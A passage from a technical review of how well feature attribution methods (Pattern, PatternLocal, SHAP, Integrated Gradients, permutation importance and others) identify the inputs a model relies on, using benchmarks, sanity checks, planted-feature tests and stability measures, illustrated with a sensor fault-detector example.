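The label is the sign of s₁·s₂, which is a version of the staircase rule. A model can recover the product exactly by computing (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), where x₃ is the noise channel. The slope of this function is s₂ for x₁, s₁ for x₂ and s₁ − s₂ for x₃. When s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, the slopes are −1, 1 and 2, so ranking the inputs by gradient magnitude puts the noise channel first.

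Let the slopes be w₁, w₂ and w₃. The covariance of x₃ with the linear function is Var(d)·(w₁ − w₂ + w₃), and the sum in parentheses is s₂ − s₁ + s₁ − s₂ = 0. The noise channel therefore gets a score of zero, and the other two features keep scores proportional to their slopes.

This derivation assumes that giving nearby examples more weight doesn't change the covariances, but in general it does. Suppose all three sources follow bell curves with variance 1, and the weighting is a bell curve with standard deviation h around the input. At the same point, the noise channel's score is 2/(h² + 1) times as large as either signal channel's score. It is 2% as large for h = 10 and equally large for h = 1. As h approaches zero, it becomes twice as large, and PatternLocal's scores reduce to the original gradient. PatternLocal removes the suppressor only if the neighbourhood is wide enough for the shared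 disturbance to show up in it, and a wide neighbourhood makes the explanation less local.

The example also departs from the statistical association property. Neither x₁ nor x₂ is associated with the label, because each is unrelated to the sign of the other signal. PatternLocal gives both non-zero scores. This seems right, but it means the property as Haufe and colleagues define it can't be the standard for this problem.

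### Tests on images with planted signals

Wilming, Budding and colleagues built a linear benchmark from 100 data sets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The signal distinguishing the two classes was in the upper-left and lower-left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the class was in the upper-left and upper-right corners, and all pixels also had correlated noise. A good explanation should therefore highlight only the left side.

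Each explanation's score was the probability that it ranked a random signal pixel above a random other pixel, so guessing gives 0.5. When the signal was strong enough for nearly perfect classification, Pattern, FIRM and the network versions of Pattern came close to 1. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, with SHAP in between. Permutation importance assigned far more importance to the upper-right corner, which had no signal, than to the lower-left corner, which had only signal and background noise.

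This result is less impressive than it looks because the benchmark defines important pixels as those associated with the class, and Pattern estimates that association, while permutation importance measures something else. The network versions also gave nearly the same map for every image, so they do little to explain why a particular alarm went off.

XAI-TRIS, a later benchmark by Clark, Wilming and Haufe, includes non-linear tasks. Gjølbye and colleagues used the version with 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, in which Tetris-like shapes lie on a noisy background. In the linear task, the class determines which of two shapes appears. In the "exclusive or" task, both shapes appear and the class depends on whether their brightness has the same sign. In the third task, the shape's position and rotation vary between images. Each task comes with either independent noise or smoothed noise, and the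 smoothed noise lets background pixels act as suppressors.

They measured how far a map's importance would have to move to land on the shapes, and what share of it was on the wrong pixels. PatternLocal did clearly better than the other methods on the "exclusive or" task and on moving shapes with independent noise. As they mixed more correlated noise into the "exclusive or" images, the other methods got worse while PatternLocal stayed stable.

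However, PatternLocal did no better than two simple edge filters, Sobel and Laplace, on moving shapes with correlated noise, and in some cases did worse. The filters mark places where brightness changes abruptly and do not use the model. They did well because the shapes had sharp edges and the background was smooth. A map can therefore score well on this task without containing any information about the model.

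The other test used brain scans of 1,007 healthy people, with artificial lesions added. Each image had three to five bright spots, either compact or irregular, and the network had to tell the two shapes apart. The table gives the errors on 2,500 test images, first for whole maps and then for only the parts with importance above 0.9 on a scale up to 1.

| Method | Distance, whole map | Share misplaced, whole map | Distance, above 0.9 | Share misplaced, above 0.9 |
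|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |

Over whole maps, PatternLocal did worse than both edge filters and Integrated Gradients. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that the second comparison is more realistic because people look mainly at the brightest parts of a map. In that comparison, PatternLocal had the lowest distance, but 83% of its importance was outside the lesions, compared with 54% for Integrated Gradients, whose results varied widely between images. PatternLocal couldn't trace the lesions exactly because it had to score patches of pixels instead of single pixels, but these figures still don't support the paper's claim that it consistently outperforms existing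 methods on both benchmarks.

The tuning may have helped PatternLocal too. The team tried 200 configurations of each adjustable method and kept the one whose maps were closest to the known answers on separate validation images. PatternLocal had four parameters to adjust, including the width of the neighbourhood, while the edge filters and the plain gradient had none. An engineer with a real detector could not tune a method this way, because there are no known answers to compare the maps with.

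### What Pattern gives up

Pattern's scores can be the opposite of what someone needs to know about the model. The table compares the perfect model for the pump example with one that ignores the floor sensor, again with variances of 1.

| Model | Permutation importance of x₂ | Pattern score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | 2 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 1 |

The floor sensor has a Pattern score of 0 for the model that depends on it and 1 for the model that doesn't use it. The score of 1 does show that the pump's shaking reaches the output, but someone who took it as a measure of reliance would keep a spare for the wrong detector.

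Pattern also can't distinguish between equally good linear models. If two accelerometers give identical readings, the models x₁ and x₂ get the same scores, although unplugging the first accelerometer would ruin only the first model. For the best linear model, the scores equal the covariances between the features and the target, which the engineer could compute from labelled recordings without a model.

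Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by keeping only the features that are both associated with the target and important to the model. This would give a scientist a shorter and safer list, but it would remove the floor sensor from the engineer's list, so she would do better to compare the two scores. A high permutation importance with a covariance near zero suggests that the model uses the channel to cancel noise, and that the channel needs a spare even though its readings are unrelated to the fault.

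## Tests on models whose relevant inputs are known

The engineer can compare two scores for a sensor only if both are correct, and she doesn't know what the correct scores are. If a thermocouple gets the top score for a cracked outer ring, the attribution method may be wrong. But the network may also have learned to tell the recordings apart by how warm the rig was, in which case the score is correct. She can't use the score's plausibility to decide between these explanations, because she wants attribution to reveal when a model relies on implausible inputs.

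Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of a cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays. The centre sees far more cancer than a general hospital, so a network may learn to detect cancer from the timestamp. If it did, an attribution map that highlighted tumours would look right to a doctor but would misidentify what the network relied on.

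Researchers have found four ways to test attribution scores against a partly known answer. They randomise a network's weights and check that the scores change, delete the top-scoring features and retrain the model, add a feature to the data that any accurate model must use, or simulate data whose causes they know.

### Randomising the weights

If attribution scores describe what a network has learned, they should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared each new map of scores with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

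The plain gradient changed a lot in both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradients at a network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same maps even when every weight was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

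With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to about zero almost at once. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same fall. The outline survives because the method multiplies an average gradient by the input's difference from the baseline. The same problem would arise with sensor data. If the gradients are random but similar in size, a 4 g burst of vibration gets absolute scores about 40 times as high as the 0.1 g readings around it, so even an untrained network would seem to rely on the burst.

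Later work found that this test is a poor way to rank methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that a method that output new random numbers every time would score almost perfectly, because its maps before and after randomization would have nothing in common. The test therefore favors noisy methods such as the plain gradient. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

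A faithful map should stay partly the same when the later layers' weights are randomized. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the output can't depend on that patch whatever weights the later layers have, so a faithful map stays blank there until the early layers are randomized too.

The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls sensitivity to the weights a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. Anyone with the detector's weights can run the test in minutes, and it may expose a method that ignores the network. However, passing doesn't show that the method attributes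 the output to the right sensor.

### Removing features and retraining

Tests that delete the top-scoring features and check whether accuracy falls have the same weakness as marginal replacement, because the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. (This is a different Hooker from the co-author of Hooker and Mentch.) They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on the altered pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore occurred because the original network had not been trained on such pictures, and only a small part came from lost information.

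The remove-and-retrain test, or ROAR, deletes the top-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels from every training and test picture, then trains five new networks from scratch. If an attribution method finds the informative pixels, the new networks' accuracy should fall steeply. The test has been applied to 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs.

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than deleting pixels at random, at every deletion level and on every dataset. SmoothGrad did no better. Two of its variants did far better than random deletion. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring alone explains only a little of this improvement, and they don't explain the rest.

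Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, largely confirmed the bad result for plain gradients. They kept only the pixels with the highest gradients, or only those with the lowest, and trained a new network on each set. On two of their four image collections, whenever they kept less than 40% of the pixels, the low-gradient pixels gave better accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, however, the gradients of a simpler network picked out useful pixels. They did so on all four collections when the original network had gone through adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to mislead it. The same method can thus fail or succeed depending on how someone trained the model. (Some methods do well throughout: *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that its maps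 pass both remove-and-retrain and weight randomisation.)

Remove-and-retrain measures how necessary a group of features is, which may differ from how much the original model relies on them. Zhou and colleagues point out that it can therefore reject a correct attribution. It would do so for the earlier model that used only one of two identical accelerometers. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every feature in a redundant set is removed.

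Their own demonstration on artificial data shows the difference between the two senses, though they read it differently. It has 16 features,

xⱼ = aⱼ·z/10 + dⱼ·η + εⱼ/10

and the target is whether z is positive. Only four features have a non-zero aⱼ, but a shared disturbance η enters all 16. Hooker and colleagues treat a ranking that puts the other twelve first as the worst possible. When they deleted features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they consider a false result. With retraining it held until they reached the four informative features.

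But the twelve features are suppressors, and the trained model uses them to cancel η. For example, suppose each non-zero aⱼ is 1 and each dⱼ is 1 or −1, with dⱼ = 1 for three of the four informative features and dⱼ = −1 for the fourth. The best linear model is then right 85% of the time. Deleting the twelve features without retraining lowers this to 58%, so the model relies on them. After retraining, accuracy is 83%, because the four remaining features can cancel η among themselves. Both tests give correct results, but only the test without retraining measures the original model's reliance on the twelve features.

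### Planting a feature

A model trained on data with an added informative feature may still ignore that feature. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which uses specially composed pictures in which some features should matter more than others. If the background alone predicts the label, a network could ignore an equally informative object in front of it.

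Their remedy is to destroy every other clue. They took photographs of two similar bird species and gave each one a new label by tossing a coin. They then altered only the photographs with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. A network that ignores the altered region can't expect to be right more than half the time. The chance that it would reach 95% on 200 test photographs by luck is less than one in 10⁴³. (The region counts for both labels, because a network may recognise a negative photograph by its missing watermark.)

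They trained 100 networks on pictures with five kinds of alteration: watermarks, blurring, pixel noise, and changes in brightness or hue. For the roughly 70 networks that passed 95% accuracy, nearly all of the total absolute score should have been inside the altered region. SHAP came closest, with 69% on average, but the region covered 40% of the picture, so scores scattered at random would have put 40% there. The gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM and LIME did worse. SHAP did best with watermarks, where its share rose as the network became more accurate during training, as it should, and fell when the original labels were allowed to count for more.

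The target of 100% is slightly too strict, because high accuracy alone doesn't prove that the rest of the picture has no effect on the output. Suppose a network's output is 10w + x, where w is 1 with the watermark and −1 without it, and x depends on the bird and ranges evenly from −3 to 3. The sign of the output always matches the label, so the accuracy is perfect. But x moves the output by 1.5 on average, and a correct method with a baseline of zero would assign x 13% of the total attribution. This can't explain every low result.

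Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews, where the label depended only on whether the articles were "the" or "a". They tested attention weights, which a language network uses to combine words and which people sometimes read as attributions. The articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight, barely better than chance given that they made up 7.9% of the words. Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the review from those alone, chose the articles almost perfectly. But when only half of each review contained informative articles, these models also chose some uninformative ones from the other half.

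### Signals the user doesn't know about

The testers in these studies knew where to look, unlike an engineer who inspects a detector for unknown faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the engineer's situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. They called a network "spurious" if adding the signal to other pictures switched more than 85% of them to that class, and "normal" if it switched fewer than 10%.

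They compared maps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives some of the averages for the tag.

| Comparison | Hands: gradient | Hands: Guided Backpropagation | Dogs: gradient | Dogs: Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network's map of a tagged picture, against the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
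| Normal network's map of a tagged picture, against the tag | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| The two networks' maps of an untagged picture | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag when the network uses it, but the values in the second row are nearly as high, and for the gradient on dogs they are higher. A user who saw the tag highlighted would therefore learn little about whether the network relied on it. Some of these apparent false alarms could be correct, since a normal network's output may change in response to the tag even when the predicted class stays the same.

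The third row applies to a user who has only ordinary pictures. The low figures for the gradient mean that the two networks' maps differed, but someone with a single network has no second map to compare, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. None of the methods was reliable for the blurred background, even when the tester knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend using a dog classifier. People who saw only the predictions of a spurious network gave a median of 4. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median of 3, whether or not they had been warned about possible spurious signals. The only group that clearly rejected the network, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, which measures a network's reliance on a concept the user names in advance.

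*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes a score for comparing types of explanation when the spurious signal is unknown, and according to its subtitle, some "May be Effective" at detecting such signals. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results carry over to time series, but a drifting thermocouple seems closer to the blur than to the tag, because drift changes a whole channel slightly and has no outline.

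### Sensor windows with a known cause

Simulation gives the most control over sensor data. A tester can generate seven channels of realistic noise, add a crack's impact to 20 of the first accelerometer's 1,024 readings, and train a network to detect it. The attribution should then identify both the channel and the moments that contain the impact, but it may identify only one.

| Where a method puts its scores | Share at the right moments | Share on the right channel | Share on the right readings |
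|---|---|---|---|
| All seven channels, during the impact | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| First accelerometer, evenly over the window | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| First accelerometer, during the impact | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first method would get full marks on a test that adds up the scores at each moment, even though the engineer can't use it to find out which sensor the model relied on. The second method would get full marks if the test added up the scores for each channel instead.

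The simulation determines which readings are informative, but not which ones the network uses. Suppose the network's first step subtracts the average of the seven channels at each moment, to remove anything they share. In the first accelerometer's adjusted reading, that accelerometer has a weight of 6/7 and each of the other six channels −1/7, so the other six together get half the total absolute weight. Scores spread over several channels would then be correct, even though they would look like a mistake by the method.

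The review of evaluation methods recommends reporting the model's accuracy as evidence that it learned the intended rule. This helps, but when sensors are redundant, many different rules can be accurate. For the same reason, *AttributionLab* (2023) tests attribution in fully synthetic settings. The paper acknowledges that these settings may look primitive compared with real data and presents them as a laboratory check before a method is used.

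Variation in a signal's timing can also make attributions misleading. Shah and colleagues found a similar problem with position, using pictures made of two blocks stacked in random order. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label, and the other held a meaningless pattern. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction, but their gradients highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always on top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit in either case.

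The gradient for one example also marks places where the signal occurs in other examples, which Shah and colleagues call feature leakage. They prove this for a simplified case, in which each input has several positions and the signal appears at one position in the first half. A very wide network with one hidden layer then has an optimal solution whose gradient is equally large at every position in the first half and zero in the second half. This gradient shows which positions never carry a signal, but not which position carries it in a given input.

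Impacts from a cracked bearing occur at a different point in each window, so the detector's gradients may highlight every moment when an impact could have occurred. Starting each window at the same shaft angle would align the vibration from an unbalanced rotor, but not the bearing impacts, which generally don't recur at the same shaft angle.

Suppose a detector adds up the readings at five moments, f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅, and a window has an impact only at the third, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The gradient is 1 at all five moments, which is correct in the sense that an impact at any of them would raise the output. Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values with a baseline of zero give 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Those methods are better for an engineer who wants to know when the impact happened, provided that zero is a sensible baseline for the channel.

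### Thousands of noise features

Adding artificial noise to real measurements is a compromise between simulation and field data. *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics* (Claborne, Flores and colleagues, 2026) used measurements of lung cells, half of them infected with H1N1 influenza. The cleaned data contained the levels of 2,146 proteins and 120 metabolites (small molecules such as sugars) in each of 60 samples. A network with one branch for proteins and another for metabolites classified the samples as infected or not, and the team ranked the molecules by their average absolute SHAP scores.

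They then added 100, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 4,000 noise features to the metabolites and trained new networks, ten times at each level. (The article gives the last figure as 40,000 in one place, but it lists network sizes for 4,000.) The noise features had means and variances taken from real metabolites. At the highest level there were 33 noise features for every real one.

To compare rankings, the team used a version of Kendall's tau that gives most weight to the top places. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In the network with smaller layers, it fell steadily as they added noise, while accuracy on new samples stayed nearly perfect. The effect was moderate: the article shows the decline in a chart and describes the values as generally high. The best metabolites lost places mainly to molecules in the other branch. Among the metabolites alone, the added noise didn't seem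 to change how much their ranks varied. (Some disagreement appeared even without added noise, between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.)

Claborne and colleagues tried to prevent the decline by enlarging the metabolite branch and shrinking the protein branch as the noise increased. Resizing made the rankings steadier but the predictions worse when the protein branch started with layers of 128 units, but when it started with 512, the rankings were steadier without resizing. They found no rule for choosing layer sizes that would make scores comparable across branches.

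The result doesn't prove that SHAP made a mistake, because each noise level required a new network. With about 45 training samples, the strongest correlation between any of 4,000 noise features and the label will typically be about 0.5 by chance. Claborne and colleagues suspect that the networks exploited such coincidences. If they did, the real metabolites' lower ranks could accurately reflect a worse model.

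The team could test whether each network relies on the added features by replacing them all with fresh noise and measuring how much the network's output changes. Because these features are independent of everything else, the replacement creates no impossible inputs. A large change would mean that the network relies on the noise, while a negligible one would mean that the error comes from SHAP.

A disconnected microphone would give a fault detector 1,024 such features in every window. The detector may have many thousands of windows, but if they come from a few recordings, it has far fewer independent examples.

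### Where attribution found the right inputs

The table compares results by method, data and task. It includes the simulation from Hooker and Mentch described earlier because it is one of the clear successes.

| Method | Data | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | ten simulated, independent features | rank features by their weights | correct for all three models |
| Permutation importance | the same, with two correlated features | the same | wrong for the forest and the neural network |
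| Plain gradient | digit always in the top block | find the digit | correct |
| Plain gradient | digit in either block | find the digit | marks both blocks, unless training was adversarial |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad | three photograph collections | find informative pixels | far better than random |
| Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad | the same | the same | no better than random |
| SHAP | bird photographs with planted changes | find the changed region | 69% of the score on 40% of the picture, best for watermarks |
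| Rationale models | beer reviews | find the planted articles | nearly perfect, but also picks uninformative articles if there are any |
| Gradient methods | X-rays and dogs with a tag | confirm a known tag | finds it, with many false alarms |
| Gradient methods | the same, with a blurred background | confirm a known blur | unreliable |
| SHAP | proteins and metabolites with added noise | keep the original ranking | ranking drifts, perhaps because the network changed |

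The successes mostly involve a compact signal in a fixed place or features that are independent of one another, and few sensor faults meet either condition. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before relying on a method, which means training a model that must use a known feature and checking that the method finds it. The engineer could toss a coin for each of several hundred healthy recordings, add a faint tone to one accelerometer whenever the coin lands heads, and train a model with the detector's architecture to predict the result of the toss. She should test it on separate recordings, because overlapping windows would let the network memorise the answers. She could then repeat the test with a slow drift of half a degree on a thermocouple. If the method finds the tone but misses the drift, she shouldn't take a low thermocouple score as evidence that the installed detector doesn't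 use temperature. If the vendor won't let her retrain the detector, she can run the test on a network of her own, though the method may work better on that network than on the vendor's.

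## Whether attributions stay stable when the data change

Suppose the attribution method passes the engineer's dry run and gives the thermocouple a low score on cracked-ring alarms. Six months later, the score has doubled. The readings may have changed because the housing runs hotter or the thermocouple has become noisier. The vendor may have retrained the detector. Or the scores may vary from run to run because the method relies on random sampling.

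She can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If she explains the same window twice with the same detector, any difference comes from the sampling. Any difference beyond that comes from the retraining if she explains old recordings with the old and the new detector, and from the readings if she explains old and new recordings with one detector. She also has to keep the method's reference data fixed. In a linear model, the SHAP score of a 60 °C reading is the weight times the reading's distance from the reference average, so raising that average from 50 to 55 °C halves the score.

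### Measures of stability

*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ways to compare two sets of scores. Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that the lists have in common.

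Suppose seven channels have scores of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05. If the channels with 0.30 and 0.15 swap scores, Spearman's correlation is 0.86, Kendall's tau is 0.71 and the top-three overlap is still 100%. If every score doubles instead, all three measures stay at their maximum. They would not detect the change in the thermocouple's score unless the thermocouple overtook another channel.

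The local Lipschitz constant does take the size of the change into account. For scores φ, it is the largest value of

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over inputs x′ near x, where the bars denote the length of a list of differences. For sensor data, the denominator mixes g with degrees, so the engineer has to choose a scale for each channel before the number means anything.

Stability is easy to achieve if the scores don't have to be informative, because a method can be stable without using the model at all. One that gives every feature the same score for every input has a Lipschitz constant of 0, and one that always returns the same ranking has a rank correlation of 1 and perfect overlap.

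Correct scores can also be unstable. The detector whose output rises from 0 to 1 between 89.95 and 90.05 °C has a slope of 0 at 89.94 °C and 10 at 89.96 °C. The gradient's Lipschitz constant there is at least 10/0.02 = 500, but only because the model itself changes abruptly.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, make this trade-off adjustable. Their method follows a path from a baseline, as Integrated Gradients does. At each step it divides the change in output among the features with weights

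exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the slope for feature i and τ is a setting that the analyst chooses. They prove that a larger τ tightens a bound on how much changes in these weights can alter the scores. They also acknowledge that a large τ spreads the scores evenly and makes features harder to tell apart. With slopes of 3 and 1, the steeper feature gets about 94% of the credit at τ = 3, a value that worked well for several of their models, and 50% at τ = 1,000.

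They report that the method is about 47 times as stable on average as the next-best method in their image tests. But the weights don't depend on how far each feature is from its baseline. Take f = 3x₁ + x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (0, 1). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. The new method with τ = 3 gives x₁ a score of about 0.94, although x₁ is still at its baseline value.

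Kiourti and colleagues object that testers often add a little noise to an input and expect the same attribution, even though the noise may change the model's output. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half the images when random noise of up to 0.05 was added to each pixel, and 85% when the noise was up to 0.06. The attributions should change in such cases, so Kiourti and colleagues propose comparing attributions only between inputs that are close to each other and produce similar outputs.

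This is an improvement, but similar outputs can still have different explanations. In the example of two alarms joined by OR, the output is 1 when only A is on and also when only B is on. A correct method credits A in the first case and B in the second, and a test based on output similarity could count this as instability.

### Random estimates

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, keep the model and the input fixed to isolate the randomness of the attribution method. They run a method 50 times on one input and estimate the distribution of each feature's scores. They then measure how well the distributions of two features are separated, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). An explanation is "k-stable" if k is the largest number of top-ranked features that are all separated from their neighbours in the ranking by more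 than a chosen threshold.

If the scores of two features follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, the separation is 0.81 when their averages differ by two standard deviations and 0.33 when they differ by half a standard deviation. Using more samples per run narrows the curves and increases the separation.

The study compared SHAP, LIME and two other methods on 50 inputs from each of four data sets. For a random forest, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's for every input in two data sets, 96% of inputs in a third and 74% in the fourth. In the first two, SHAP had enough samples to give almost identical scores in every run.

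A high k can reflect differences too small to matter. If a method gives two features scores of 0.3001 and 0.3000 in every run, their separation is 1. A low k may also be correct, because two accelerometers that contribute equally should have overlapping scores. Conti and colleagues found that k fell when they packed more features into the same range of true importances.

### Retraining

Retraining can change attributions even when the data stay the same. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and the random order of the training examples. Their accuracies were all between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each picture, they computed the average gradient map and the standard deviation of each pixel's gradient across the networks, then divided the overall size of the average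 by the overall size of the standard deviations to get a signal-to-noise ratio.

The ratio of the average map's size to the variation between networks was between 0.44 and 0.59 across the data sets in the main comparison. Even at 0.59, the variation is about 1.7 times as large as the average map. In a separate comparison, fixing the starting weights raised the ratio from 0.69 to only 0.83, so the order of the examples matters too. Attributions from SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also varied enough to suggest qualitatively different explanations.

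Averaging the maps of n networks divides this variation by √n, so about 12 networks would make the signal twice as large as the noise. Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging for people who want to learn about the data. However, an averaged map, like the averaged rankings discussed earlier, doesn't describe any one installed detector.

The differences can be larger if the training data vary as well. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, trained models to distinguish two types of leukaemia using 7,129 gene measurements from 72 samples. Three models trained on different splits of the data all classified their test samples perfectly, but their top three genes by SHAP differed.

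Their remedy is to draw many random resamples of the data, fit a new model to each, and compute SHAP scores on the examples left out of that resample. Adding up the absolute scores gives each feature one total per model. The RoSHAP score is

(1 − P₀) · m² / s

where P₀ is the share of models in which the total is zero, m is the median of the non-zero totals and s is the standard deviation of the totals. A feature with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50 if its total is never zero. If the standard deviation is 5, it scores 20.

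They tested this on simulated data with 600 examples and 1,000 features, ten of which were related to the target. RoSHAP ranked eight of those ten in its top 12, whether it used 1,000 resamples or ten. A single SHAP run ranked four in its top 12 according to the paper's text, or five according to its results table, and gave the strongest feature a score of zero.

Because the formula divides by s, a feature with a tiny but very steady contribution can get a huge score, and this test doesn't expose that weakness. A median of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.0001 gives 100, twice the score of the feature with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. If the sensor windows overlap, the engineer would also have to resample whole recordings instead of single windows.

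For a software update, the engineer needs to compare two particular models. In *Delta-Audit*, Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) subtract the old model's attribution scores from the new model's scores on the same inputs. They tested 45 pairs of models on three small data sets. Making a gradient-boosted model's trees deeper shifted its scores the most. The top ten features were identical in five pairs, but this mainly shows that the comparison finds no change when there is none. Three of these pairs were nearest-neighbour models that differed only in how they search for neighbours, which doesn't affect the neighbours they find.

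Without a baseline, she can't tell whether an update changed the thermocouple's score more than ordinary retraining would. If the vendor allows it, she could train ten detectors on the old data with different random starts and see how much the score varies.

### A sensor that becomes noisier after deployment

The two accelerometers measure the same vibration, which had a variance of 1. The quieter one, A, had a noise variance of 0.25, and the other, B, had a noise variance of 1. Training gave A a weight of 0.667 and B a weight of 0.167. If A deteriorates and its noise variance rises to 4, only the readings change until the model is retrained. The table gives the results for A with the old model and after retraining.

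| | Before | A noisier, same model | A noisier, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (the plain gradient) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.111 |
| Permutation importance | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.59 | 1.19 | 0.20 |
| Typical effect | 1.11 | 4.44 | 0.12 |
| Model reliance (ratio) | 7.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Model's mean squared error | 0.17 | 1.83 | 0.44 |

The gradient stays the same because it is a weight of the model, and nobody has changed the model.

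Each score is the weight times the reading, so mean absolute SHAP is proportional to the standard deviation of the readings. The variance of the readings rises from 1.25 to 5, so their standard deviation and mean absolute SHAP both double. The typical effect is proportional to the variance, so it quadruples.

Permutation importance is the model's error with A's readings shuffled minus its error with them unshuffled. Shuffling doesn't change how noisy the readings are, so A's noise adds the same amount to both errors and cancels. This leaves 2w_A(1 − w_B) times the variance of the vibration, or 2 × 0.667 × 0.833 = 1.11. The earlier formula, 2w² times the variance of the readings, works only when the weights are the best ones for the data. The ratio of the two errors, however, falls from 7.7 to 1.6 because the noise adds the same amount to both.

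Retraining accounts for the new noise by cutting A's weight to 0.111 and raising B's to 0.444. All of A's scores then fall. A rise in the SHAP score therefore doesn't mean that A has become more useful. The old model's error of 1.83 is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting the average vibration.

Permutation importance can also mislead the engineer here. Replacing all of A's readings with their average would reduce the error from 1.83 to 0.72, but A's importance is still positive, so she might conclude that the model predicts better with A than without it. Shuffling A's readings removes the signal but keeps the noise, while replacing them with a constant removes both.

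Suppose A's new noise also has a correlation of 0.5 with B's, perhaps because a pump now shakes both. The variances are the same as before, so the SHAP averages don't change. But A's permutation importance falls to 0.89, and B's falls from 0.11 to −0.11. Shuffling B now reduces the error because it stops B's noise from adding to A's.

### Noise in a glucose monitor

Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, tested a fixed model on increasingly noisy readings. They used about six months of glucose monitor readings, taken every five minutes, from each of 225 adults with type 1 diabetes. They computed 29 features covering up to the past week and trained XGBoost to predict whether glucose would fall below 70 mg/dL within an hour. They tested the model on patients who were not in the training data.

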